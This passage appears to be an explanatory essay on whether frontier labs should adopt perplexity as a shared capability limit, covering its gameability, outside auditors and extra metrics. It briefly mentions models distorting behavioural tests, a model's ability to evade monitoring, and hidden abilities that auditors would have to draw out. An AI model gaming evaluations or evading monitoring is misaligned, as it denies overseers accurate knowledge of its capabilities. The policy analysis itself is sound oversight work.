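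### The case for an imperfect shared measure

Larsen and colleagues would still like companies to adopt the limit. They think outside experts could easily build a common test set, auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, and companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. They also think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They worry more that developers would keep inventing better training methods without using them, and that progress could then jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods.

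Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, a gain that a compute total does not capture. It may also be harder for the model to distort than a test of behaviour, since it only involves predicting existing text. Mowshowitz adds that the most useful comparison at first is between successive models from one company, where the choice of tokens and test data can stay the same.

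A fixed measure can be useful even after people adapt to it. Researchers could show that cars' actual emissions were drifting away from the official figures only because every manufacturer had to report a result from the same test. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish are already useful in this way, and neither company had to accept a limit to publish them.

If perplexity were used as a ceiling, a low enough score could be a good reason to stop and run many more tests. But a score on the permitted side would be almost no evidence that a model is safe, because reinforcement learning can add further capability. Kaplan proposes also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Each is harder to measure than perplexity, but gaming one of them is more likely to show up on another. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed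 Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

Someone other than the developer would have to check any of these figures. Larsen and colleagues say competent auditors would need to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff.
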